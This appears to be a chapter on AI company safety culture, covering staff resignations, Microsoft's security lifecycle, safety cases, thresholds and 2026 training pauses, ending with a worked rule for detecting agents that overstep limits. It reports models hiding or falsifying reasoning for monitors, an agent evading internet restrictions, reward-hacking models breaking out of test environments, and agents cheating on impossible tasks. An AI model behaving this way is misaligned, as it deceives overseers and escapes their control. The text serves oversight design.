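Exit agreements can restrict what employees say after they leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, or risk losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. He refused. After the press reported the terms that May, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them, and the company dropped them and said it would not cancel anybody's vested equity. In July 2024, a co-founder of Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement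 terms, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached far more people. He called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He described his decision as mostly "a gradual emotional thing" that "snapped" after incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in.

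Several colleagues elsewhere in the industry spoke up within days. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people at the top have already heard the warning, and staff need them to decide what to do about it.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to give people an alternative to leaving. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it that week and urged those who remained to consider "how to use your leverage in staying". The Irish Times reports that the coalition wants to create stronger safeguards and help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. This is more practical than general alarm, because staff can check whether a company is keeping the commitments it has published. It is too early to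 know whether the coalition can make a company keep them.

Kokotajlo and Coxon achieved different things. Kokotajlo objected to particular contract terms, which OpenAI could remove within days. Coxon objected to the race to build superintelligence, which no single company could end by changing a document. He brought the subject to Congress and the public, but it is hard to separate his effect from that of the summer's incidents.

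Boisjoly and McDonald both opposed the Challenger launch, but they fared differently after they testified. Their company shut Boisjoly out of the work on the boosters, and he left. It demoted McDonald, but after members of Congress threatened its contracts, it put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He was able to stay and fix the seal because people outside the company protected him.

### The staff who are missing from the record

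Most of what the public knows about opinion inside AI companies comes from people who chose to speak. Seetharaman reports that employees in videos recorded by Palisade Research said their fears were sincere and that companies value people who build new models more than those who urge caution. This fits the obstacles Widder and colleagues found, and the example of the invented engineer whose performance review rewards a launch. But the interviewees were not a representative sample, and people who feel unappreciated have more reason to give such an interview. A company could check whether it values model builders more by comparing their promotion rates with those of safety staff.

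*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

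OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denies that the models are hard to control.

The report is hard to assess because the sources are anonymous and Mills describes no test in enough detail for an outsider to check it. Axios' editors had acknowledged the same weakness in September in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). They called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. That access is a good reason to investigate the warnings, but not to believe every detail.

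IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. A congressional hearing could establish what the tests found. But Congress has not yet passed the law meant to protect the employees, so they would be testifying about confidential work without that protection.

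Even the sources in Mills's report disagree. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. Staff who think the danger is exaggerated hardly appear in the report. That doesn't show they are rare, because an engineer who thinks the latest model is fine has no urgent reason to call a reporter. She may also find it awkward to disagree if her chief executive warns of catastrophe. Colin Fraser of Meta, unusually, criticised the warnings under his own name.

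Several other groups are missing from the public record. Contractors and people on work visas have more to lose by talking, and American reporters seldom hear from engineers at Chinese AI companies. Nobody writes an article when an engineer tells her manager about a flaw and the manager fixes it, so the public record makes internal routes look worse than they are.

If Anthropic and OpenAI had only 5,000 employees between them, 25 sources would be half a percent of the staff. Those sources could represent most of their colleagues or hardly any. An anonymous survey of all staff, with the response rate published, would be much better evidence. It should ask whether people have raised a safety concern in the past year, what happened to it, and whether they have kept one to themselves.

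## Building safety concerns into development work

A company that asks its staff about safety and hears many concerns still has to change how its engineers work, and make the change last after people stop feeling alarmed. Microsoft did both after its chairman issued a warning in 2002, and two decades of records show how well the changes worked.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates emailed all of Microsoft's full-time staff that security now came before new features. He called the goal "trustworthy computing". According to Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy*, worms and viruses such as Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" had recently exploited the company's software. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, called this the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed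 than the others because it came from the top of the company. The Register noted that Microsoft had taken years to stop its email program from opening malicious attachments automatically. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2002) couldn't tell whether the email was a real change or marketing.

Microsoft then stopped developing Windows while its engineers took security training and searched the existing code for flaws, a step too expensive to be only marketing. That July, Gates told customers that the company had taken 8,500 engineers off development, and that the halt had lasted nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, puts the halt at 10 to 12 weeks.

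Senior leaders authorised a permanent process about two years later, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) adds security work to every stage of a product. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the stages:

1. Requirements: a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, who stays with it until release.
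2. Design: the team lists what an attacker might want, how they could reach it and what would stop them. This is threat modelling. Features that few customers need stay off by default.
3. Implementation: engineers follow coding standards, review one another's code, scan it for known kinds of mistake and feed the program malformed input to see what breaks.
4. Verification: everyone spends a period looking for security flaws, including in old code that nobody has changed.
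5. Release: the central team carries out a final review, two to six months before the software is finished.
6. Support: when somebody reports a flaw, the team works out how it got through and corrects the tools or the training.

The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable step and had much less faith in attacking the finished product. If the final review found many flaws, the earlier stages had failed, and the product team was supposed to revisit those stages as well as fix the flaws. The reviewers also re-examined bugs that the product team had first classed as security problems and later dismissed.

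### What the vulnerability figures show

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw. It reported that Windows 2000 Server had 40 bulletins rated critical or important in its first 320 days on the market, and Windows Server 2003 had nine. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 for the older system and 24 for the newer one. The drop is 78% in Microsoft's figures and 61% in the eWeek figures.

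Both falls are too large to be due to chance, but the SDL was not the only difference between the two products. Microsoft had no "important" rating in 2000, so it regraded the older bulletins to make the comparison possible, according to its *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004). This meant that Microsoft was rating the severity of flaws in its own products. Bulletins also cover only the flaws that somebody finds, and attackers have more reason to study widely used software. MCP Magazine's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the new generation of server systems would take several years to reach even half of the installed base.

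Lipner and Howard also compare two other products over equal periods before and after a security push. This comparison has a different weakness, because researchers may have found the easy flaws first. The push missed serious flaws too. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread by exploiting a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, which had been on sale for less than four months.

The best evidence for the SDL comes from Microsoft's web server, which Code Red had attacked. In the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft issued one security bulletin for the new version of the server, and the flaw was in a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard call it premature to claim conclusively that the SDL works, though later in the same paper they write that experience shows it is effective. The SDL probably did reduce the number of flaws, but nobody can say by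 how much.

### Why the change lasted, and why it weakened

Gates's email started the work but could not have sustained it for years on its own. Microsoft made the SDL compulsory for any software that handles personal data, runs in an organisation or connects to a network. Engineers had to take training every year. Product teams could not approve their own releases, and executives were to receive regular figures on each team's progress. Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small so that product teams remained responsible for flaws in their own products.

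Customers and attackers also kept supplying evidence of mistakes, so a team that grew careless would eventually see its own in a security bulletin. Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* credits the SDL with helping to reduce critical vulnerabilities in 2011 to their lowest level in five years.

Even so, Microsoft's focus on security faded. In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported on hackers linked to China who had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and thought the company had drifted from what Gates had asked for. Microsoft then tied part of its top executives' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review.

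Existential risk lacks most of what sustained the SDL. Gates could point to worms that had already cost customers money, but human extinction has no precedent. Lipner and Howard could argue that fewer patches and happier customers repaid the cost, but a company can't measure what it earns by averting a catastrophe. An AI team therefore has to count smaller incidents that might lead to a catastrophe, such as an agent using a password it was told to leave alone. These counts are an imperfect substitute because a model with no small violations may still behave differently once it is more capable.

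### Practices a team can adopt

Most research on safety practices inside AI companies concerns fairness and privacy, and relies on interviews. It is more useful for understanding how a practice fails than for estimating how often practices work.

A company can place specialists in its teams, much as Microsoft assigned security advisers. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied such specialists, called "ethics owners", in Silicon Valley for their 2019 article *Owning Ethics*. The owners had to turn public criticism into company procedure, and they worked within the industry's usual assumptions that talented engineers can be trusted to sort things out, that problems have technical fixes, and that a solution must suit the business. An owner who accepts all of these assumptions can improve a product but will struggle to argue against building it. The role becomes mere paperwork when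 engineers send the owner a document to sign and everyone else stops thinking about the problem.

Checklists become a formality even more easily. In 2020, Michael Madaio and colleagues published a fairness checklist they had designed with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners thought a checklist could help people who were already raising concerns, because they would no longer have to justify each question. They also feared that teams would tick the boxes without discussing them, especially if the checklist didn't fit their existing work.

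Surgery shows that this fear is reasonable. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after surgeons adopted a checklist that made the team stop and talk. When 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced checklists, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all of these hospitals reported using the list. Perhaps many teams completed it without the conversation, but the earlier study may also have exaggerated the benefit because it had no control group.

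Some activities get engineers talking about values without a form to fill in. Katie Shilton, who observed a university laboratory in Los Angeles that was building phone apps to collect data about people's movements, called these activities "values levers" in 2013. One was to have the engineers test the apps on themselves. Seeing their own movements on a map made privacy a design problem that they wanted to solve. Similarly, an engineer who builds agents could give one access to her own files for a day, then read everything it did. But Shilton was in the laboratory to encourage these discussions as well as observe, and they may stop when such a person leaves. They are also pointless if the design is already final.

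In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that its project has failed badly, and each person writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in 2007, cited a 1989 experiment as showing that this kind of thinking makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for an outcome. But the experiment showed only that people who treated an outcome as certain gave more reasons and more specific ones. Nobody measured whether the reasons were correct. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a pre-mortem reduced their confidence in it more than other methods of criticism did, which is useful if the plan is bad. A pre-mortem is only a formality if the team holds it after fixing the launch date and files the answers. For each reason, the team should either change the plan or explain in writing why it didn't.

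All of these practices take time that engineers could spend on work their managers reward. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations and found that responsible-AI work often came on top of people's official duties, and its benefits rarely showed up in their employers' measures. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people and found that launches took priority over the concerns of those who pushed for such work, and that reorganisations broke up the relationships they had spent months building. Those who pushed for the work bore the risk personally, and people from marginalised groups felt it most.

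Promotion criteria can shift some of that risk to the company. The engineer with the logs would have moved them long ago if doing so had counted in her performance review. But a company that rewards engineers for the number of safety reviews they complete will get many reviews, not necessarily useful ones. It would do better to reward finding a flaw or running a test that changes a decision, even if the change delays a launch. Managers also have to protect people whose careful tests find nothing, or engineers will learn to exaggerate their findings.

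### Thresholds, safety cases and outside evaluators

Frontier AI companies have more formal rules for the most severe risks. To set a capability threshold, a company names a dangerous ability, decides how to test for it, and states in advance which safeguards a model with that ability must have. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its Astra model might be Critical for hacking, it began monitoring all use of the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

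Thresholds can fail because the company chooses the test, interprets it and can rewrite the rule. They may also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its behavior, not its capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman called this a normal decision about a model users would not have liked.

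Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported on 1 December that they want companies to prove their safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

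Here p is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that came next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments, so lower perplexity is better. Jakub Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

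A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training. For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents can't harm anyone outside the company. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, such as that agents can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice if they did, and that staff could then stop them in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as a failed attempt to break out or a timed drill, and critics can then challenge the weakest claim.

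OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the technical guidelines:

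- don't reward models for cheating;
- hide a model's reasoning from the automatic grader, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it;
- use partly trained models to attack the test environment and find its gaps;
- keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter.

The last item is almost exactly what the invented engineer has been postponing. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, the guidelines also say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. Their performance reviews should cover the safety case and the response to any incident. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

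Safety cases can become form-filling, even where lives depend on them. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. They had left about 40% of the hazards open. Giving a reviewer a veto helps only if the reviewer reads the safety case expecting to find mistakes.

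Outside evaluators have less reason to assume that all is well. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors, discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit are in a weaker position because they depend on an invitation. They would need access to internal models and records of failed tests, and a contract that the company can't end over a finding it dislikes.

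### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work at least twice after the Hugging Face break-in. In August it announced a two-week halt to RL training on its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones. It also said that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by roughly 20%. IT之家 reported that an agent in training got around the restrictions on internet access on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

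Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring, before the July incidents. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Setting criteria is better than setting a fixed period, because a team can't return just by waiting.

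In April Anthropic also froze changes to its RL environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating. To learn how much such problems matter, it trained a model on 80 environments that a model could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the public models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Anthropic ran and judged this experiment itself, and training on 80 faulty environments is an extreme case, but the result suggests that fixing training tasks is safety work.

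Anthropic still had not been thoroughly checking transcripts of tests run by other organisations, and its models broke into outside systems during such tests. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, the first incident went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, the kind of mistake that Microsoft's final review was designed to catch.

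A safeguard can also exist on paper without running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its own risk report, for which it deserves some credit.

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. Anyone can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but outsiders cannot check its test results. METR and Redwood Research examined records of the July break-in at OpenAI, which provides some independent confirmation of that incident but not of the later pauses. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was still only planning a similar review with METR at the end of August. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about the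 150 engineers or the 11 days.

The companies have announced more measures since October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI also says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom, and says it made this decision independently of any incident.

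David Robinson worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he left because the company deals with problems only once they emerge, and that he cited a "kill switch" that had failed to stop an agent. OpenAI tightened its rules after each incident, which mostly supports his criticism. Microsoft also acted only after the worms, but it had time to recover. Robinson objects that a company could not recover from a permanent loss of control.

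### From a concern to a rule

Suppose the team with the logs now has another concern, "the agent may act outside its authorised scope". Nobody can work on a concern worded that way, so the table shows what the team could write instead.

| Element | What the team decides |
|---|---|
| Concern | During an evaluation, an agent may try to use a machine, account or network that its instructions forbid. An attempt counts even if a safeguard blocks it. |
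| Owner | The engineer who maintains the test environments, with a named deputy. Either can stop a run without asking anyone. |
| Test | 300 runs of puzzles that have no permitted solution, in a sealed environment with a decoy password within reach. |
| Threshold | No attempts in 300 runs. |
| Decision rule | If there are none, the next evaluations can begin. If there are any, they wait until the team has found and fixed the cause and completed 300 clean runs on new puzzles. Only the heads of research and safety, together and in writing, can make an exception. |
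| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or its permissions change. |

The puzzles are impossible because OpenAI's agents were most likely to cheat when a task couldn't be solved. The right response is to stop and report that there is no permitted solution. Anthropic has added a similar task to its tests, but it advises outside testers to use solvable tasks in ordinary evaluations. The team should therefore use impossible puzzles only in this sealed test.

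Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over a claim such as "You do not have internet access". In Anthropic's own incidents, the claim was false, and the models may have explained away signs that they were attacking real systems.

The team chose 300 runs because of a short calculation. If an agent breaks the rules in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is

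(1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 1%, but that may not be low enough. If the company runs 10,000 evaluations a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 attempts a month. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. The team can use its result to justify starting the next evaluations inside a sealed environment, but not removing the seal.

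More runs don't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, so the owner should also read a random sample of transcripts from ordinary evaluations.

The decision rule requires a fix before a retest because otherwise the team could rerun the test until the model passed. A model that breaks the rules 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The owner should record every attempt, including the failures.

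A monitor checks for the same violations during the ordinary evaluations. The team can borrow OpenAI's rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It should also add the automatic pause for alerts that nobody acknowledges, since some will come at night. The records go to storage that agents can't write to, so the engineer gets her two weeks to move the logs.

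On 1 March, someone from outside the team rereads twenty alerts that its members dismissed and counts the exceptions. If the two heads have granted every request for one, the team no longer has a threshold. If the rule has never delayed anything, either the agents are behaving well or the monitor is missing violations. The reviewer can test the monitor by planting a fake violation without telling the team. If no alert follows, the clean record is little evidence that the agents have behaved well.
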